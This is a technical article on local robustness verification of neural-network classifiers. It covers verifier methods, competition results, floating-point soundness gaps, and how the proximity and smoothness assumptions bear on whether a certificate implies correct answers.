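# Proximity and smoothness assumptions in local robustness verification

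## What a local robustness proof establishes

Local robustness verification is a family of methods for proving that a classifier, usually a neural network, gives the same answer for every input in a small region around a chosen input. It grew out of the discovery that a change too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but even a tiny region holds too many inputs to test them all, so showing that it contains no adversarial examples takes a proof. Engineers want such proofs for networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where proving that no small change will alter an answer can seem close to proving that the answer is safe to act on.

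Inferring the second statement from the first requires two assumptions about the world that the network models. The proximity assumption is that similar inputs should get similar answers, and the smoothness assumption is that the modelled quantity changes without jumps. Judging either assumption requires knowing what the proof establishes without them.

### Classifiers, distances and balls

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network N does this by computing a score for each class and returning the class with the largest score, written argmax N(x). The network computes these scores through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common such function is the rectified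 linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers match the labels on a collection of examples.

Beyond its training examples, a network's answers ought to match the true labelling, the function that gives every input its correct class. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a function f that models human perception, and treat the network as an approximation to f learned from finitely many examples. Nobody can write f down for photographs, and people know its values almost only for images they have labelled.

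"Nearby" has to be defined by a distance. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, and L∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. These distances rank changes differently. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is a change of 784 in L0, about 0.11 in L2 and only 0.004 in L∞.

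The ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. A network is locally robust at x for radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x).

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) already used the definition in this form. An equivalent version is easier to compute with. It uses the margin, which is the score of the network's answer minus the score of a rival class. Leaving ties aside, the network is locally robust exactly when the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every rival.

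A certificate, meaning a proof of this property, covers one input and one radius. Katz and colleagues list this as a drawback because the property may not hold at unchecked points. The usual practice is to verify the balls around each input in a test set. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider this useful for comparing networks but say it guarantees nothing about balls outside the set.

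### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A network with one input x and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(2x − 1) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x), illustrates the procedure. Its margin is h1 − h2, and it outputs class A if the margin is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0.8, h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0.2, so the margin is 0.4 and the network outputs A.

With a radius of 0.1, the ball is the interval from 0.7 to 0.9. On this interval, 2x − 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. These values are all positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and h1 lies in [0.4, 0.8]. By the same reasoning, h2 lies in [0.1, 0.3]. The margin, h1 − h2, is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Because it is always positive, the verifier can certify A for every input in the interval without checking each one.

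With a radius of 0.2, the ball runs from 0.6 to 1.0, and the same arithmetic puts the margin in [−0.2, 1.0]. A negative lower bound does not refute robustness by itself, since the true minimum may be higher. But at x = 0.6 the units are 0.2 and 0.4, so the margin is −0.2 and the answer is B, which makes 0.6 a counterexample. The answer switches at x = 2/3, so any valid certificate at 0.8 must have a radius below 2/15, or about 0.133.

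Interval arithmetic is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for analysing programs. The analysis replaces the exact set of values that a program can reach with a larger set that is easier to handle. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that whatever holds for every value in the larger set also holds for every value in the exact set. However, the extra values can cause false alarms, where the analysis fails to prove a property that is true. Suppose the second unit were ReLU(x − 0.4). Over [0.7, 0.9] it takes values in [0.3, 0.5], and the interval bound on the margin becomes [−0.1, 0.5], which does not prove robustness. The real margin is (2x − 1) − (x − 0.4) = x − 0.6, which is at least 0.1 throughout the ball. The interval calculation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x, so it pairs the lowest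 h1, at x = 0.7, with the highest h2, at x = 0.9.

Linear bound propagation fixes much of this by tracking formulas in x, whereas interval arithmetic tracks only numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version behind the widely used CROWN verifiers. If a unit's input is positive throughout the ball, ReLU leaves its formula unchanged, and if the input is negative throughout, the output is zero. If the input can take either sign, the method encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines. For example, at radius 0.4 around x = 0.8, 2x − 1 ranges from −0.2 to 1.4, so the lines have slope 1.4/1.6 = 0.875. Working backwards from the margin to the input, the verifier obtains a single linear function of x that is a lower bound on the margin throughout the ball. The minimum of this function over the ball has a simple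 formula. The verifier returns "robust" if the minimum is positive and "unknown" otherwise. In the variant network, both units' inputs stay positive, so the linear bounds are exact and the verifier certifies robustness.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains a counterexample, and complete if it certifies every ball that contains none. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex achieves completeness by using constraint solving to search the ball for an input that receives a different class. Every ReLU is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, and once the state of each one is fixed, only linear constraints remain. In the original example at radius 0.1, both units are active throughout the ball. Class B would require 3x − 2 ≤ 0, hence x ≤ 2/3, and no such x lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The constraints therefore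 have no solution, which proves that the ball contains no counterexample.

Verification is difficult because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Reluplex postpones splitting the problem into cases and uses bounds to show that many units cannot change state within the ball. Most leading verifiers now combine case-splitting with linear bounds in a scheme called branch and bound. They compute the bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and bound each part again.

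### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Another certificate takes much less computation and needs only one number per pair of classes, computed in advance. That number is a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin at x is m, it stays positive at every input closer to x than m/L, so the network is locally robust at every radius below m/L. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes the test as m > L·ε for each rival class and reports that it takes milliseconds per input.

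*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives the constant from the weights for the L2 distance. Multiplication by a matrix can stretch the distance between two vectors by at most a fixed factor, the matrix's operator norm. ReLU never stretches a distance. The product of the norms therefore bounds how much all the layers but the last can stretch a distance. Multiplying that product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the output matrix gives the constant. In the one-input network, the first layer has weights 2 and −1, so its norm is √5. The margin has weights 1 and −1, so its norm is √2, and the product is √10, about 3.16. Dividing the margin of 0.4 by 3.16 certifies every radius below 0.126. The true limit is 0.133, because the margin's steepest slope is only 3. In deep networks such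 overestimates can compound from layer to layer, which is one reason researchers who rely on these certificates train their networks to keep the constants small.

### The state of practice

The fullest public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The track also includes properties of flight advisories, power grids and database indexes, and the proposers of several image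 benchmarks had removed the easy cases, so these results do not give a success rate for local robustness.

The largest network in the track has 138 million parameters, with problems that range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Most image problems are more modest. Typical L∞ radii are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, or one, two and eight brightness steps per pixel. One 2026 benchmark shows where the limits now lie. Its proposer trained six networks with a method meant to make them easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

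| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

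Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it depends on the verifier as well as the network. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may be due to the time limit. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

The share of inputs that can be certified also depends heavily on the random seed used in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, changing only the seed. They stopped each run once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then tried to certify 100 images per network with α,β-CROWN. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, the share of certified images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation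 of 28.9 points. For networks detecting frost in images of Martian terrain, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements in certified robustness reported by eleven papers, which were at most 9.85 points and had no confidence intervals.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, partly because Le and Cao used ordinary training. Much of the work on certified robustness trains networks for certification, and their experiment doesn't show that such networks vary as much. The spread was also widest at the radius where about half the images passed, which is where a small change in a network's robustness changes whether the most images pass. Still, all ten networks were tested on the same digits with the same correct labels and were almost equally accurate, so the number of certificates depended on the networks'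 weights.

### Proofs over real numbers, networks in floating point

A certificate can be wrong if the program that issues it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found a bug in an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier that an attacker could exploit by rescaling a network's weights. On one MNIST network, the certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they constructed adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. The verification competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

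Even if the programs had no bugs, a subtler gap would remain. Nearly all these proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, but its 32-bit version sometimes does.

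Whether rounding matters for certificates seems to depend on who supplied the weights. Murray tested a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of soundness over the real numbers, using three ordinarily trained image networks. At their standard L2 radii (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), a search found no certificates that rounding had made false. It found failures only at radii of roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still received certificates, 24 of which were demonstrably false. The same alteration to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.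 The search was not exhaustive, so these are minimum counts.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One of their networks scored 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and every verifier they tested missed at least two of the planted behaviours. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for a network downloaded from a stranger, though a minor one at ordinary radii if the users trained the network themselves. Murray also shows how to close the gap for some networks, by adding to the Lipschitz test a proven bound on how far rounding can move the scores.

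If the verifier is sound and accounts for rounding, a local robustness proof establishes what the network answers around one input, without using the true labels. For the one-input network at x = 0.8, the proof uses the weights, the input, the distance and the radius of 0.1 to conclude that the answer is A from 0.7 to 0.9. The proof would still hold if the correct class at 0.8 were B. It would also hold if the correct class changed from B to A at 0.75, in which case the certificate would cover wrong answers between 0.7 and 0.75. Certified accuracy does use a human label, but only for the input at the centre of each ball. For the rest of the region, Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that all the points have the same true class, and they leave it to the user to specify a region where that is so.

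## The two assumptions defined

The assumption that all points in a region have the same true class is a local form of proximity. Writers on verification usually mention proximity together with smoothness, and they take formal definitions of both from earlier work. Taken literally, both assumptions are false for almost any classification task. Weaker versions can be true, and the value of a certificate depends on which of them holds.

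### From a NASA memorandum to a claim about verifiers

The proximity and smoothness assumptions come from a NASA technical memorandum, van Wesel and Goodloe's *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). The memorandum groups the assumptions behind a learned controller by whether they concern its operating environment, hardware platform, data or learning algorithm. Proximity and smoothness are data assumptions, as is the assumption that the samples are independent and come from one distribution.

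To formalise proximity, van Wesel and Goodloe take a learner f and a test T that returns "true" when two things are close by some chosen standard. Proximity then means that, for any inputs a and b,

T(a, b) ⟹ T(f(a), f(b)).

Van Wesel and Goodloe describe smoothness as a property of the "underlying model". They argue that interpolation makes little sense without it, because nothing is known about the space between two values. Formally, a smooth function has derivatives of all orders everywhere in its domain. They also warn that neither assumption always holds.

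The paper's worked example is an automatic gearbox whose controller learns by trial and error when to change gear. The controller takes the car's speed, the engine's speed and the current gear as inputs, and chooses whether to shift up, shift down or stay. The paper lists both assumptions for this system. But no output lies between shifting and staying, so a controller that sometimes shifts out of third gear and sometimes stays in it has to switch abruptly somewhere.

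Two years later, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed the kinds of evidence that could show a learned component to be safe. It described two verifiers that produce proofs, one based on constraint solving and the other on abstract interpretation, and called both "reliant on the assumptions of proximity and smoothness", citing the memorandum. In the journal version, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) extended the claim to all formal verification methods. They were concerned that people who don't understand the application can't easily tell whether two inputs are similar, or challenge the smoothness assumption when the modelled domain has discontinuities.

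The concern is justified, but the claim that verification relies on smoothness can't be right as it stands. The journal version itself cites verifiers for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The outputs of these classifiers are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the boundaries. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, which compare input values with thresholds. Suppose a single tree outputs A when x is above 2/3 and B otherwise. To certify A for every x from 0.7 to 0.9, a verifier only has to check that 0.7 is greater than 2/3, and the jump at 2/3 doesn't affect the proof.

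### What the definitions rule out

When outputs are classes, two outputs normally count as close only if they are equal. If two inputs count as close when they are within some fixed distance δ of each other, proximity requires any two close inputs to have the same class.

An MNIST image x of a 3 can be blended into an image y of an 8 in ten equal steps, where the k-th image is x + (k/10)(y − x). No pixel differs by more than 1 between x and y, so each image is within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of the one before. If any two images within δ = 0.1 of each other must share a class, the first blend must be a 3 because x is a 3, the second must be a 3 because the first is, and so on up to the tenth, which is the image of the 8. A smaller δ only makes the chain longer, with 255 steps at δ = 1/255. The same argument works for any two inputs in a connected domain, meaning one that is all in one piece,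 so the whole domain would have to be a single class.

Numerical outputs don't have this problem because small differences add up. If each of ten steps changes a predicted temperature by at most 0.1 degrees, the whole chain can change it by as much as a full degree. With class labels, if no step changes the class, the chain can't change it either.

If the domain includes only inputs that occur in practice, the chain may break, because people may never write a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. Proximity can then hold as long as inputs from different classes keep a minimum distance from each other (the class separation). But a certificate covers every input in its ball, including those that never occur.

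The chain argument applies to trained classifiers too. A network can't be locally robust at every input for the same radius, however small, unless it assigns every input the same class. The one-input network of the previous section changes class at 2/3, so no sound verifier could certify it as robust at 0.7 for a radius of 0.1.

The smoothness assumption also fails if smoothness means having derivatives of all orders, because a classifier with two or more classes cannot even be continuous. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove that a classifier on a box of real-valued inputs is continuous only if it is constant. Continuity is a much weaker condition than smoothness, requiring only that the output change as little as one likes when the input changes little enough. Zhou and colleagues set the distance between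 any two different classes at 1, so an output change smaller than 1 is no change at all. A continuous classifier would therefore be constant in some small ball around every input. The region belonging to each class would then be an open set, meaning that it contains a small ball around each of its points. Two or more such regions would divide the box into separate open pieces, which is impossible because a box is connected.

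This result is stronger than the chain argument, which needs one distance δ that works everywhere. Under the theorem, the ball can shrink from one input to the next, and the classifier must still be constant. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by allowing a classifier to return more than one class. If a classifier returns c₁ for inputs up to 0 and c₂ for inputs above 0, its tightest robust approximation returns both classes at exactly 0. They prove that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must return more than one class for some input.

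Smoothness can therefore hold only for a number used to determine the class, such as a network's score or, in the physical world, a temperature or a distance. Even for scores, the formal definition fits badly. ReLU has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above it and no slope at zero, so a ReLU network generally has kinks where derivatives don't exist. The network is still Lipschitz because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. Zhou and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant using Clarke's generalised gradient, which replaces the missing slope at a kink with a set of slopes (for ReLU at zero, every value from 0 to 1).

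The definition also includes very steep functions. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) has derivatives of all orders for every k, but when k is a million, it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over an interval about 0.00001 wide. A proof needs a limit on steepness, which the definition does not provide.

### The domain, the network and the sample

Part of the confusion is about what the assumptions describe. Van Wesel and Goodloe list proximity as an assumption about data but define it for a learner. Their "underlying model" could be the learned program or the process that generated the data. Ashmore and colleagues describe smoothness as a property of the model but worry about discontinuities in the domain being modelled. The domain, the trained network and the data sample can each have or lack either property, and a verifier deals with these three very differently.

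For the trained network, proximity within one ball is local robustness, which the verifier is trying to prove and so can't assume. Interval bounds and case-splitting don't require the network to be differentiable. A Lipschitz certifier needs a bound on steepness, but it computes one from the weights. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and even a good approximation is intractable in general. However, a sound certificate needs only an upper bound.

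A verifier does not use the domain's true labelling. The true labelling needs to be constant throughout the ball only if someone wants to interpret "the answer never changes" as "the answer is always right".

Smoothness can give a reason to believe that the correct class is constant around an input x. If the class is already known to be constant there, smoothness adds nothing. Suppose the correct class depends on whether some quantity q is above a threshold. If q is a distance m from the threshold at x, and changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, then the correct class stays the same at every distance below m/L. A Lipschitz certificate uses the same calculation, but with a bound on how fast the network's output changes instead of a quantity in the world. For example, if an alarm should sound above 90 °C, the temperature at x is 80 °C, and one unit of input change can alter it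 by at most 5 °C, then the alarm should stay silent for every input less than 2 units from x. An engineer might get the figure of 5 °C from physics. For photographs of cats, nobody has a suitable q or a bound on how fast it changes.

If a data sample contains two examples 0.1 apart with different labels, proximity fails at that distance. Finding no such pair proves very little, because the inputs between the examples have no labels. Van Wesel and Goodloe class proximity among the properties that are difficult to verify statistically. A finite sample of exact values can't even disprove formal smoothness, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with distinct inputs, and polynomials have derivatives of all orders. A sample can disprove a Lipschitz bound, however. If two measured values differ by 1 at inputs 0.1 apart, every constant below 10 is wrong.

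The survey's claim therefore holds for a safety argument that uses a verifier's result, but not for the verifier itself. Whoever makes such an argument must supply the missing premise about the domain.

### Weaker versions

For a function F with Lipschitz constant α, ‖F(y) − F(x)‖ ≤ α‖y − x‖ for all x and y. Such a function can have kinks but not jumps, and its rate of change is at most α. Requiring the same small α everywhere suits classification poorly. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* that a good classifier may need to change sharply near class boundaries and hardly at all elsewhere.

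One paper shows that a small Lipschitz constant can conflict with fitting the training labels. It writes each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the labels of two different classes are exactly 1 apart under the L∞ distance. A function with Lipschitz constant α can match both labels only if the two inputs are at least 1/α apart. For the image datasets examined, a constant that is not large (the paper gives 4 as a rough figure) would keep the training error from reaching zero. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, a network built to obey a strict Lipschitz bound misclassified 20.9% of clean test images, against 11.9% for an ordinary network. The two networks also had different architectures, so the bound may not explain the whole gap.

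Their alternative restricts the requirement to a set R of chosen inputs, such as the training examples, and a radius r. It requires that

‖F(x + e) − F(x)‖ ≤ α‖e‖ for every x in R and every e with ‖e‖ < r.

Suppose two training examples, at 0 and 1, have different classes, and the classifier switches at 1/2. Because its output jumps, the classifier has no Lipschitz constant. Yet it meets the local requirement with α = 0 and r = 1/2, since its output doesn't change within that distance of either example. A certificate needs proximity in this local form, applied to the true labelling with α = 0, which means the true class must be constant around the chosen input but can change elsewhere.

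Choosing the centres leaves open how many inputs lie too close to a boundary. The learning theorists Ruth Urner and Shai Ben-David address this with probabilistic Lipschitzness, which limits how often proximity can fail. For class labels, the condition amounts to

Pr[some x′ within distance λ of x has a different class] ≤ φ(λ),

where x is a random input from the distribution D of inputs that the classifier will meet, and φ is a function that shrinks towards zero as λ does. If D is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true class changes at 2/3, the inputs within λ of the change make up a share 2λ of the total (for λ up to 1/3). At a distance of 0.1, proximity fails for 20% of inputs and holds for the other 80%. If instead D produced no inputs within 0.05 of the boundary, φ could be zero for every λ below 0.05.

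The chain argument does not refute this condition, because the links that cross the boundary are among the permitted exceptions. However, the condition only describes averages. In the uniform example, about 200 of 1,000 test inputs drawn from D would have a ball of radius 0.1 that contains a change of class, and the condition does not identify which ones. Someone trying to cause errors could also deliberately pick inputs from that 20%.

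Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, uses density differently. Its smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together in a high-density region, where inputs are common, should have similar outputs. Despite the name, this is closer to what van Wesel and Goodloe call proximity. The related cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster probably share a class, so class boundaries should run through regions where inputs are rare. The method relies on chains of small steps, in which a label spreads from one example to its neighbours throughout a crowded region and stops where inputs become rare.

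However, these assumptions give little support to a certificate for an image. Nearly all the points in an L∞ ball around a handwritten 3 show that 3 with faint speckle over its 784 pixels, which pens and scanners rarely produce. An assumption restricted to common inputs therefore does not determine the class of these images. The better reason to call them all 3s is that a person would still see a 3.

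### When neighbours disagree

Proximity fails completely for parity, the function that returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so with eight bits, each of the 256 inputs has eight neighbours at an L0 distance of 1, all in the opposite class. If a classifier is locally robust at radius 1 around an input and classifies that input correctly, it is wrong on all eight neighbours. If it is locally robust at radius 1 around every input, the chain argument shows that it is constant, so it is right on exactly half of the 256.

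Parity is nevertheless easy to compute by counting ones, and anyone can check a parity program by running it on all 256 inputs. Proximity fails because similarity is measured by the number of differing bits. If the distance compared only whether the two counts of ones were odd or even, inputs from the same class would be at distance 0 and proximity would hold perfectly. Proximity therefore depends on both the labelling and the distance.

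Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, use eight-bit parity, built from nested exclusive-or operations, to teach students about "anti-learning", a term from earlier work for models that consistently do worse than guessing on data they were not trained on. In one test, they trained models on 255 of the 256 patterns and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. Naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each bit separately, got every pattern wrong.

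That score follows from the perfect balance of the data. The failure of proximity doesn't explain it, because naive Bayes doesn't compare distances. Leaving out one even pattern leaves 127 even patterns and 128 odd ones. Each bit value of the missing pattern now occurs in 63 of the 127 even patterns, slightly under half, and in 64 of the 128 odd ones, exactly half, so every piece of evidence slightly favours the wrong class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would also get every pattern wrong, but it would do so because proximity fails.

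Van Wesel and Goodloe write that a complete breakdown of proximity can lead to anti-learning, citing a cancer study. In *Large Validation of Anti-learnable Signature in Classification of Response to Chemoradiotherapy*, Kowalczyk, Greenawalt and colleagues tried to predict from gene activity which of 25 patients with oesophageal cancer would respond to treatment. Most of their classifiers fitted the training patients almost perfectly but did worse than chance on the patients held out. Reversing the predictions made them useful. To test whether this was luck, the researchers shuffled the patients' labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. When the classifier used many genes, its performance with the real labels was below the lowest 1% of the shuffled results. This is decent evidence of a real pattern in these data, though all of it comes from the same 25 patients.

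A second medical case is weaker. Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013), in *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, tried to tell stage 2 from stage 3 tumours in data from 462 patients. Average accuracy across five algorithms and three sets of attributes was 42.8% to 46.7%, depending on the test procedure. Their inverted models reached 54.7% to 58.5% before further tuning, but these figures are the original test results subtracted from 100, so they don't show that inversion would work on new patients.

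Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005) concluded in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron* that anti-learning is a property of data sets and is distinct from overfitting. A model that has only memorised noise should do about as well on new data as guessing. To do reliably worse, it must have learned a real pattern and predicted the opposite of what it indicates.

*Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) shows how that can happen, using a game in which gains and losses cancel out. In each round, one player wins or loses heavily, and the others split the opposite amount equally. The label records whether the heavy result was a win or a loss, and any given player's heavy results are either all wins or all losses. With four players, a big win for player 1 might be (3, −1, −1, −1), a big win for player 2 (−1, 3, −1, −1),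 and a big loss for player 3 (1, 1, −3, 1). The two wins are about 5.7 apart in L2 distance, while player 1's win is only 4 from player 3's loss. Two results with the same label are therefore farther apart than two with opposite labels, unless the same player had the heavy result in both rounds.

Kowalczyk proves that a broad family of classifiers, including common kinds of support vector machine, must then do worse than guessing when the sample is small. He measures the chance that a classifier scores a random win above a random loss, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 200 equally likely players, half of them winners, and ten training examples, he proves that this chance is at most 0.1. In his experiments, the effect disappeared as the training set grew. Once the sample includes a heavy result for most players, a new result usually has a close match with the right label.

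Anti-learning is therefore poor evidence that proximity fails at the small distances that certificates cover. In the four-player game, every possible result within a distance of 1 of (3, −1, −1, −1) is also a big win for player 1. If a classifier answers "win" at that point, a certificate of radius 1 there would cover no possible result for which "win" is wrong, even if the classifier did worse than guessing on players it had never seen win or lose. In parity, the correct answer changes at the smallest possible step, so every certificate that covers more than its own centre also covers wrong answers.

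## From an unchanging answer to a correct answer

Suppose a verifier has certified a network N at an input x, and an engineer wants to conclude that N is right throughout the ball. If f is the true labelling, the argument runs as follows:

1. The network is right at the centre: N(x) = f(x).
2. Its answer is constant on the ball: N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in the ball.
3. The true labelling is constant on the ball: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball.
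4. Therefore the network is right on the whole ball: N(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ in the ball.

The network is correct at x′ because N(x′) = N(x) = f(x) = f(x′). The verifier proves only the first equality, that the network's answer is constant. For a test input, a human label is used to check the second, that the network is right at the centre. The third equality rests on the assumption that the true label is also constant, which is the local form of proximity. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) describes this as an assumption that people usually make implicitly.

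If the network is wrong at the centre and the other two premises hold, it is wrong on the whole ball, and the certificate proves that no small change to the input will correct it. If the network is right at the centre and its answer is constant, it is right on the whole ball if and only if the correct class is also constant there. If the correct class changes anywhere in the ball, the certificate guarantees that the ball contains an error.

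The one-input network from the first section switches from B to A at 2/3. If the correct class switches at 0.75, the network's certificate at x = 0.8 for radius 0.1 is still valid, but the network is wrong from 0.7 to 0.75, a quarter of the certified interval. A perfect classifier, which computes f itself, fails the same robustness test because its answer changes at 0.75. A verifier would return an input such as 0.72 as a counterexample, although B is the correct answer there.

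### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Whether the perfect classifier has a fault at 0.8 depends on what counts as an error. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing different definitions has led to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

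Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the answer at the changed input. Each risk is the probability, for an input x drawn at random, that the ball of radius r around x contains some x′ with

- N(x′) ≠ N(x), for prediction-change risk;
- N(x′) ≠ f(x), for corrupted-instance risk;
- N(x′) ≠ f(x′), for error-region risk.

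Prediction-change risk is the probability that local robustness fails at a random input. Corrupted-instance risk treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, whose original class the classifier should recover. Error-region risk uses the correct class of x′ itself, and at radius zero it equals the ordinary error rate. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give the last two the more descriptive names "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball", respectively.

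The definitions agree when two conditions hold, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity. Every ball contains its own centre, so a classifier passes the constant-in-the-ball test at x exactly when it is right at x and its answer never changes within the ball. If it is right at x (initial correctness), the test is the same as the prediction-change test. If the true labelling is constant on the ball (truth proximity), then f(x′) = f(x), so the constant and exact tests are the same. When both conditions hold at every input that can occur, all three risks are equal.

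The same reasoning limits how far the risks can differ when the conditions sometimes fail:

prediction-change risk ≤ constant-in-the-ball risk ≤ prediction-change risk + ordinary error rate,

|constant-in-the-ball risk − exact-in-the-ball risk| ≤ Pr[f is not constant on the ball around x].

Both conditions can be reasonable for photographs. If human judgement defines the true labelling, and the changed picture looks the same to people, the correct class has not changed.

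When the true labelling changes within the ball, a network that is right at the centre can still make two kinds of error elsewhere in the ball. In a sensitivity error, the network's answer changes although the correct class does not, while in an invariance error, the correct class changes but the network's answer does not. A certificate rules out sensitivity errors but not invariance errors. Some definitions also leave out invariance errors. For example, one definition in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) counts only changes to the input that preserve the true class. Under this definition, both the perfect classifier and the one-input network pass at 0.8, and the network's wrong answer at 0.72 does not count.

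### What the risks are in the one-input example

If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.1, the perfect classifier fails the constant-in-the-ball test at every x from 0.65 to 0.85, because each of those balls contains the change at 0.75. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 0.2. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, since it is never wrong. The other values follow in the same way:

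| Classifier | Error rate | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, switches at 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One-input network, switches at 2/3 | 0.083 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.283 |
| Always answers B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

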